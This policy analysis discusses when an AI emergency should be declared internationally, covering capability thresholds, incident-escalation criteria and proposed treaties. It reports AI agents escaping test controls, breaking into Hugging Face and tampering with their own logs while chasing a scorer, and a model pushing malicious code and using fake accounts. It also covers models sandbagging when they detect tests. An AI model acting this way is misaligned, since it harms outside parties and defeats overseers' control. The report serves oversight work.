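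Combining many benchmarks into one index helps with saturation, since harder tests can replace the ones that models have mastered, but it doesn't give the index a consistent unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI improvement in equal steps, as Celsius does for temperature. A trigger based on the rate of progress would need such a scale, whereas a simple threshold only requires that a higher score means a more capable model.

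A trigger would also change companies' incentives. Companies now want high benchmark scores because they are good advertising. If a high score could bring emergency measures, a company would have reason to hold back its best model, or to submit one with too little computing power to score well. So the reliability of today's scores is only weak evidence that scores would be reliable as a trigger.

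### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some tests measure a dangerous ability directly. In their safety frameworks, developers name abilities that would be too risky without stronger safeguards, and say how they will test for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one kind of test for biological weapons, novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helped.

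Each framework contains a set of triggers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a capability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It also calls for estimates of when models will pass the highest tier. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on development or release.

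An international trigger could borrow a lot from these frameworks, but companies generally write their own thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. The nuclear accident convention has the same weakness, because the country that had the accident judges whether it matters abroad. There is already evidence that outside checks make a difference. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research in February 2026 and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic relied on.

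Small changes in how evaluators phrase a question can also change a test's result a lot. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise his argument, the researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to guide a novice through the practical work. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade sceptical policymakers, such as a randomised trial.

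A low score on a capability test is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. Models can notice signs that a set-up is artificial, such as unrealistically tidy files. If a model then gives weaker answers than it would in real use, its score understates the danger. Pachocki expects awareness of testing to increase further as models improve. An oil inspector would have a similar problem if a tank's gauge read lower whenever someone came to check it.

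Tests of ability are somewhat harder for a model to fool than tests of behaviour. A model can fool a test of behaviour just by acting well while evaluators are watching, but to fool a test of ability it has to do worse than it can without making the failure look deliberate. Evaluators can make this harder by using realistic tasks, or by training a copy of the model to do its best on them. But they can rarely be sure they have seen everything a model can do, especially if its performance keeps improving with more computing power.

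### How much AI speeds up its own development

If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, models will reach every other threshold sooner and governments will have less time to respond, though faster AI research isn't an emergency in itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings the gains that would normally take two. The doubling counts only if it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

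METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to measure the speed-up. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They compared progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

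| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a compute threshold could have missed the acceleration.

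Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could speed up its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. But METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

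According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the acceleration in AI progress is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

Even people with good access disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version said the true figure might exceed 2, and METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers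 at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't, but Ajeya Cotra of METR later concluded from METR's report that the company had crossed it.

These estimates are too uncertain for anyone to say confidently whether the speed-up was just below or just above 2. The oil trigger has the same problem, because a small difference between supply forecasts can determine whether a loss reaches 7 per cent.

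### Observed and expected progress

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Zinner quotes, that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model didn't appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy's condition is that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling.

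The oil treaty has a very similar rule, which also covers losses that "can reasonably be expected", because an export cut takes weeks to reach importers. Benchmark scores are also delayed, because they improve only after researchers have made discoveries and trained a model with them. On 2 November Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. A trigger that required observed results could easily come too late, so it makes sense to include expected results as well.

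But when a war closes a strait, the event that will cause the shortage has already happened, and officials can estimate the loss from known shipments, whereas Anthropic was forecasting the abilities of models that might not exist yet. It didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it, and it redacted METR's discussion of such forecasts.

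The oil treaty also uses the word "reasonably", but it lets other governments check the Secretariat's data and ask for a finding. Nobody outside Anthropic can formally challenge the company's expectation or require it to make a finding.

Anthropic may have found it easier to decide that it had met the threshold because the immediate consequences were fairly light. Its policy calls for closer records of important AI development work, ambitious security research and more thorough checks on its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

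### What oil has and AI lacks

The IEA can calculate a 7 per cent loss of oil supply because it counts oil in barrels, compares supply with the average of four earlier quarters, and receives regular statistics from governments and companies. AI has no equivalent unit, baseline or source of regular statistics.

Without an agreed unit, different measures of AI progress can lead to different conclusions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. A government that wanted to avoid activating a trigger could cite the fourth measure.

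The choice of base period can matter even more. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier had already become about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were emerging. METR's base period begins just before that jump. Suppose a treaty came into force whenever AI progress reached twice its base rate:

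- With METR's base period, progress across all developers is 1.4 times as fast as before, so the condition fails.
- With the two years before April 2024 as the base, it is about 1.9 × 1.4, or 2.7 times as fast, so the condition holds.

This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of models, but it shows that negotiators could decide the outcome by choosing the dates. Anthropic's policy tries to avoid this by using a baseline without significant AI contributions to research. That baseline is closer to what matters, but it gets harder to estimate each year as fewer researchers work without AI.

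Regular reporting would be the easiest of the three to create. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between activities such as serving customers and developing more capable models, and that an independent auditor check the figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a start by publishing their loss curves, though each chose what to publish and when. The IEA's data were never perfect either, because many oil companies didn't report to it directly.

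Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the task is also becoming harder. If governments want a base period from before AI research is heavily automated, they need to collect the data soon.

A trigger based on one dangerous ability avoids some of these problems. Evaluators only need to find out whether a particular model lets people do something dangerous that they couldn't do before. They don't need a unit for AI capability in general or a measure of how fast the whole field is moving.

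### A specimen capability trigger

CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from a think tank before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, favoured starting with thresholds in words and turning them into numbers later. It argued that imperfect thresholds were better than none. But the WHO's committees have applied a definition in words very inconsistently, so it is worth trying to write a numerical version from the start. The following specimen uses biological weapons, and its figures are illustrative:

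| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selection | A developer reports any model, released or not, that took more than 10^25 operations to train, reaches a set score on a quick biology test, or is the developer's most capable. Any one of these is enough. |
| Indicator | The increase in the share of novices who complete a harmless set of laboratory tasks when they have the model's help. Experts choose tasks about as difficult as those needed to make a biological weapon. |
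| Threshold | An increase of at least 15 percentage points in two out of three trials. |
| Evaluators | Government AI institutes in three countries. Each runs its own eight-week trial with 200 novices, half of whom use the model with its safeguards removed. |
| Expected results | The institutes can make a finding early if they can reasonably expect the model to reach the threshold. They must publish their reasons, leaving out dangerous details. |
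| Default | If a developer doesn't provide the model within 14 days, the institutes treat the threshold as met. |

The selection rule avoids the main fault of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which required every condition to be met at once. An efficient model might fall below the compute threshold but still be selected because it did well on the quick test. The default gives companies a reason to cooperate. If the rule needed evidence from an unwilling company, that company could benefit by delaying.

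Suppose 10 of the 100 novices without the model complete the tasks, compared with 26 of the 100 with it. The increase is 16 points, so that trial meets the threshold. A second such result would be enough for a finding.

Random variation would still cause errors. If 10 per cent of novices would succeed without help, a model that truly raises that rate by 20 percentage points would miss the threshold in about 16 per cent of single trials, and one that raises it by only 10 points would reach the threshold in about 18 per cent. Requiring a model to reach the threshold in two trials out of three reduces these error rates to about 7 and 9 per cent, but requires 600 volunteers.

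Governments worried about a catastrophe might accept more false alarms and lower the threshold to 5 points. A model that gave no help would then have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in two trials by luck. If the institutes tested ten such models a year, they would have a false alarm roughly every two years. Larger trials would produce fewer false alarms but cost more.

More volunteers wouldn't help if the trials tested the wrong tasks. Suppose a model adds 25 points in all three trials because it is very good at explaining laboratory technique. A real attacker's main obstacle, though, might be getting the materials, which the trials supplied to everyone. The institutes would apply the rule correctly, and governments would begin emergency measures against a danger that the model had barely increased.

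The trigger could just as easily miss a real danger. Another model detects from the standard tasks that it is being used in a trial, and gives vague advice. It improves novices' results by only 8 points each time, which is too little for a finding. Thieves then steal the model, retrain it to answer fully and use far more compute on each question than the institutes did. Their version would have improved novices' results by 30 points.

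Timing could also cause a missed alarm. The developer has 14 days to provide the model and the trials take eight weeks, so a finding could come ten weeks after the institutes ask for the model. Under the IEA treaty, by comparison, at most about 24 days pass between a finding and oil sharing. Thieves could copy the model in the third week, while the institutes were still running their trials. The rule on expected results is meant for such cases, but it would require officials to act on a forecast that the developer would probably dispute.

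## Which AI incidents should set off an international response?

An incident trigger depends on something that has already happened, such as an attack by an AI system or the theft of a dangerous model. California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, mostly those that have done serious harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which incidents other countries need to act on. The rule would probably have triggered a response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, although about a week late. It might not have triggered one to the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that two AI companies announced in December, which affect far more countries.

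### What developers already have to report

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Generally 15 days after discovery |
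| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same serious incidents, with extra detail on serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a breach that the model probably helped to cause |

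A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Neither law requires developers to report near misses separately. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can learn of a near miss from a report on another incident, which could be a four-weekly update or a final report up to 60 days after that incident ends. The office may learn of it sooner if the developer updates its safety framework or its report on the model, but the developer judges whether the near miss is important enough to require an update.

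These rules are also regional. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world. But as of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues found no developed reporting system that was mandatory, specific to AI and international.

### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues compared these three sets of rules with incident systems in health, finance, aviation, nuclear safety and other fields. They collected 27 possible criteria and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be applied with the information people would realistically have. An assessor works through the resulting flowchart in order and reaches one of three outcomes: "escalate" (mobilise an international response), "alert" (send information or support) or "discard".

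1. **Was AI a cause?** The assessor records whether an AI system was in the chain of causes, and with what confidence. A doubtful case stays in the process while someone looks into it.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exempt military or national security systems. The proposed rule exempts nothing.
3. **Does the incident call for immediate escalation?** It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment. It also does if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down. None of these requires any harm.
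4. **Is it part of a pattern?** The assessor groups incidents that share a root cause and adds up their harm. They must fall within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, 60 days if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models behave in the same way.
5. **How bad is the harm?** The assessor rates it on a five-level scale in each of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category means escalation.
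6. **Does containing it take action abroad?** Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. So is harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action in another country.
7. **Does permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, the incident escalates even when it has stopped spreading.
8. **Was it a near miss?** The outcome is an alert if the harm that someone narrowly averted would have reached Level 4 or 5, and if the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries.

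Any one of several conditions can lead to escalation. When assessors don't know whether damage is permanent, they start from the worst plausible estimate and revise it as they learn more. This makes sense because governments can call off an unnecessary response but can't undo a permanent loss.

The list of criteria leaves out intent because assessors can rarely determine it early. The WHO's rules likewise don't distinguish between deliberate and natural outbreaks.

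The rule on harm in two countries looks far too loose because it sets no minimum severity. Read literally, it would set off an international response if a chatbot gave bad refund advice to one customer in France and another in Spain. Almost every widely used model does some small harm in two countries. Requiring at least Level 3 ("substantial") harm in each country would fix most of this problem.

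### What happened when the criteria met real incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, and changed details of each to see when the outcome would change.

Five incidents were escalated: an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries, the mass production of sexualised images by xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence. Two led to alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The other three were discarded under the criteria, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

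The criteria worked best for single, serious events with a clear cause. In other cases, even the people who wrote the criteria had trouble applying them. They discarded a case of AI-assisted military targeting because of a military exemption, although their second criterion says there are no exemptions. They also give two conflicting accounts of why the Grok case escalated. In one, the combined harm of the images was severe enough. In the other, the severity scale failed and the case escalated only because the harm had crossed borders.

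Ten incidents assessed by the rule's designers can reveal faults in the rule but can't show that it is reliable. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might make different judgements. A better test would be to give the same case files to officials in several countries and see how often they reach the same outcome.

### Problems with severity scales

The laws and scales now in use set different thresholds for serious harm. Under the EU Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious. SB 53 sets no minimum number of deaths when they result from stolen weights or loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 casualties. If a model contributed in some other way to an accident that killed 30 people, the developer might have to report it under the EU Act but not under SB 53. The gap is larger for financial harm. EU rules on computer failures in the financial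 sector count losses above €100,000 towards a "major" incident, while SB 53's threshold for damage is $1 billion.

The five-level scale falls between these extremes, but Gomez and colleagues found that it hardly worked for psychological harm and manipulation. Its descriptions of Level 4 fit physical and financial damage, but not emotional dependence, humiliation or suicidal thoughts. It also rates harm to children the same as harm to adults.

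Another problem with rating each category separately is that an incident at Level 3 in five categories doesn't escalate on severity, but one at Level 4 in a single category does. Adding the ratings together wouldn't help, because nobody has shown that two Level 2 harms are as bad as one Level 4 harm. A simple fix would be to escalate any incident that reaches Level 3 in, say, three categories, though that figure would be as arbitrary as the oil treaty's 7 per cent.

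Other scales classify incidents by the response they need instead of the damage they do. The Future Society, a think tank, distinguishes an AI incident from an AI emergency, which it defines partly as a threat that needs immediate national or international intervention. Officials can't use that definition to decide whether to intervene, because they would have to know the answer already to apply it. One of the WHO's conditions for a pandemic emergency has the same problem.

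### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues first warn that rules based on confirmed harm trigger a response too late. Suppose thieves copy a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may notice within hours, but under SB 53 the theft becomes reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which might happen months later in another country. The developer may never hear about the harm, and the hospital that treats the victims won't know that a model was involved.

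They would therefore escalate before anyone is hurt if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm. Older triggers can also apply before harm occurs. The oil treaty covers losses members can reasonably expect, and the nuclear notification convention covers releases that are only likely.

Early triggers, however, depend on a judgement about danger, which the developer usually makes. OpenAI closed the account of a user in Canada over violent activity but didn't tell the police, because the case didn't meet its own threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting. A rule against waiting for harm would have helped only if that threshold had been lower.

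### Harm that builds up

They also warn that rules written for single incidents miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate Level 2 or 3, so a rule applied to each image separately would never trigger escalation, however many there were. EU financial regulation already handles a similar problem by adding together related computer failures over six months.

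Grouping incidents takes data that no single company has. If three companies' chatbots encourage the same kind of delusion, each company sees only its own cases. Even pooled company data would have missed the Russian influence operations, which left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them.

Some harms never start or stop clearly enough to count as incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fired whenever this number was above zero would never switch off. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, want governments to define an acceptable baseline and how large a change from it should cause escalation. If the rate rose to 0.10 per cent with the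 same number of users, more than 200,000 additional people would show these risk factors, even though no single event had occurred.

A company's reported rate could rise above the baseline because it got better at spotting distressed users, just as countries that tested more people reported more COVID-19 cases. A rule that penalised the increase would discourage companies from looking for such users. Until governments agree on baselines, each company decides for itself how much of this harm is normal.

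### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack. No one had told them to attack. They were trying to score well on a test of hacking ability, and their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

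OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity causes an outage, but the leaders handling it don't know what the May signs meant |
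| 8–13 July | The core of the attack, reaching its peak from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion, discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

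The victim knew about the attack before the developer did. OpenAI (2026) describes telling Hugging Face, a software supplier and the owners of other affected services, but doesn't mention telling any government. On 24 July the company promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It published one on 26 August.

The proposed criteria would probably have led to escalation for loss of control. Gomez and colleagues word that condition in two ways. Their summary describes a system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer", which clearly happened. The criterion itself requires that the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene. OpenAI could presumably have switched off its computers at any time. But on the day of the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so the company could hardly have confirmed that it was in control.

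Under either wording, nobody could have made the finding before 19 or 20 July, about a week after the worst of the attack ended. Hugging Face knew earlier that an AI agent had broken in, but it couldn't know whether the agent's developer had lost control of it. A better-worded rule wouldn't have prevented the delay, which came from OpenAI's poor monitoring.

A trigger could have fired six weeks before the attack if the signs in late May had counted as loss of control. But such behaviour seems fairly common. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log them all and investigate the worst. Everyone would soon tire of an international response to each, so an alert or an entry in a shared log would suit these incidents better.

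Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, didn't apply to the hacks. The law's closest category is a model that deceives its developer, since the agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions. But to use that category, California would have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, says it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law after the governor vetoed a broader one.

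If the EU Code applied to a model that OpenAI never meant to release, the company would have had until about 25 July. It went public four days earlier.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, also published in October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

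In this case a government ran the test, so it didn't have to rely on a company to report the evidence. Other governments and developers had no detailed public account until about three months later.

The criteria wouldn't have led to escalation, because no harm was reported and the institute was running the test itself. An alert would have been more likely, depending on how bad the averted harm could have been. Malicious code might affect only a few people in an obscure project but do severe damage in software that thousands of companies use. There is some reason to think the failure could happen again. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real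 use.

The case for an alert is stronger under the rule on patterns. In the same month, models from two developers attacked outsiders during tests of hacking ability, which is similar behaviour in different models well within the 90-day limit. Together the two incidents did little more harm than the Hugging Face attack alone, so grouping them wouldn't raise the severity rating much, but governments would have learned that the problem wasn't confined to one company. They could have seen the connection in a shared log in July or August if the institute had reported its test promptly.

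SB 53 wouldn't have covered the test. Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived a stranger, while the law covers deception of the developer.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

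The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

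The flowchart starts with a detected incident, but in this case nobody attacked anyone, no model escaped, and no harm came to light. Three of the criteria could only apply to harm that had already occurred. The heading of the remaining criterion, "near miss or hazard", fits this case. But the first question under it is whether someone closely averted an incident, and strictly speaking there was no incident to avert. An assessor could reasonably choose either "alert" or "discard".

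This gap is serious because, of the three events, this one most clearly needs cooperation between countries. Banks and governments everywhere use the same few algorithms, and replacing them takes years, so a country that learns of a weakness late will also be late to start replacing its systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, and it might be less willing to tell anybody.

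The obvious fix is to add a fourth condition for immediate escalation, met when an AI system, or someone using one, discovers a weakness in technology that many countries depend on. This is close to a capability trigger because it is based on what a model has shown it can do, but officials would be responding to one confirmed discovery instead of a test score.

Such a trigger would need secrecy, at least at first. An attacker who hears that an algorithm is weak knows where to look, whereas an outbreak doesn't spread faster because foreign officials know about it. If every government got full details within a day, some would probably use them for spying before fixing their own systems. A first notice could name the systems to replace and the deadline without describing the weakness, though even that would give attackers a hint.

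### Would the WHO's questions have done better?

Under Annex 2 of the health regulations, a state must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes. Adapted to AI, with limits on foreign software or online services in place of travel bans, the answers might be:

| Question | Hugging Face | UK test | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Arguable | No | Not yet |
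| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk to other countries? | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Might other countries restrict trade or services? | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Result | Notify | Borderline | Notify |

The questions handle the cryptography case better than the flowchart does because they cover risks to other countries as well as harm already done. They also take minutes to answer. Their weakness is that "unusual" will soon be a poor guide to how serious an AI incident is. An agent breaking out of a test was unprecedented in July 2026, but by the twentieth time it would be routine and no less dangerous.

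The time limits would have made little difference in the Hugging Face incident. With 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to notify, the deadline would have been 22 July, three days after the security alert on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't encourage companies to discover incidents earlier, and may even give them a reason not to look hard. It could instead run from when the company should reasonably have noticed the incident, although an investigator could establish that only afterwards.

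The WHO uses these questions only for reporting, not for declaring an emergency. Asking them first, then applying stricter criteria for escalation, would limit missed incidents at the reporting stage without turning every report into an international crisis.

### Attribution

For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A rule that required the name of the responsible developer could not have taken effect until 20 July. Gomez and colleagues are right to ask only whether AI was involved, and with what confidence. Similarly, the WHO's reporting rules don't require a confirmed cause.

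The ricin case shows how hard the first criterion is to apply. A doubtful case should stay open while someone investigates, but Gomez and colleagues discarded this one while AI's role was still unknown. There is a good argument for keeping such cases open a little longer when the possible harm is very large.

Responsibility can also be shared. In the British test, Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking and left internet access on. If reporting duties fall only on "the developer", a tester may assume the developer will report, and the developer may assume the tester will. Requiring both to report would produce some duplicates, but these do much less harm than an unreported incident.

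SB 53 uses a stricter standard, under which a model must "materially contribute" to the harm. That is reasonable for deciding who should pay, but it is poor for an early warning because lawyers could argue for years about whether a model's contribution was material.

### Why companies might not report

Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers usually see a danger first and have the least reason to report it. OpenAI's legal troubles will have reminded its competitors of this. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

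OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was collecting evidence, so silence would have been risky. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request may not mean that the company has changed its view of the law, because a company that has already been embarrassed by disclosing an incident loses little, and may gain, if its competitors have to disclose theirs too.

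International rules on air accidents separate safety investigations from blame, so pilots and airlines have less to lose by being frank. AI rules could reduce the fear of reporting in a similar way, by barring prosecutors from using a company's prompt report of a near miss as evidence against it. The protection shouldn't cover the conduct itself, or a company could avoid liability for reckless testing by reporting it.

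Outside investigators also help, provided they choose what to investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI. They state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI had limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs of late May fell outside that period, as did the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems the following week.

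The most reliable remedy is probably to let someone other than the developer report. The WHO's rule on imported cases works this way. A similar rule for AI would have let Hugging Face notify an international body by 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

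## Who would declare an AI emergency, and what would follow?

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, and no treaty attaches obligations to one. Several groups have proposed arrangements that would change this. The proposals differ most over who decides whether there is an emergency, and several leave open what happens if no one decides. The record of older emergency triggers in other fields suggests that light duties, such as notifying other governments, could start automatically. A pause in AI training would need a vote, and in practice the United States and China would each have a veto.

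### The proposals

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect binding international rules on AI only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, they therefore propose that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft of the amendment was complete years before enough governments were willing to adopt it.

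Governments would also agree on "red lines", and a breach would activate prepared protocols, such as one for reporting threats from AI-designed biological weapons. Each government would also have domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies quickly, temporarily restrict AI services and contact other governments. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to have a formal role in crises, but they don't specify whose finding would activate the protocols or emergency powers.

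Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, safety institutes would test every model above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments should ensure that its development paused, without voting on it first.

But the default is ambiguous, because under the same provision developers are also expected to convince the institutes that a model's risk is acceptable. If an institute has tested a model for three months and still can't tell whether it is, the provision could mean that the developer must stop because it hasn't convinced the institute, or that training continues because the institute has found nothing. The treaty would also need a rule for disagreements between institutes. The home country's institute may be the only one with enough access for the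 most sensitive tests, so an American institute would probably judge American models, and its government wants American companies to stay ahead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations from the start. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body could tighten the ban immediately by lowering the compute limits or widening the restrictions on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either government could end an emergency measure by withholding its approval.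 A general veto over the technical body's decisions might let either government act sooner.

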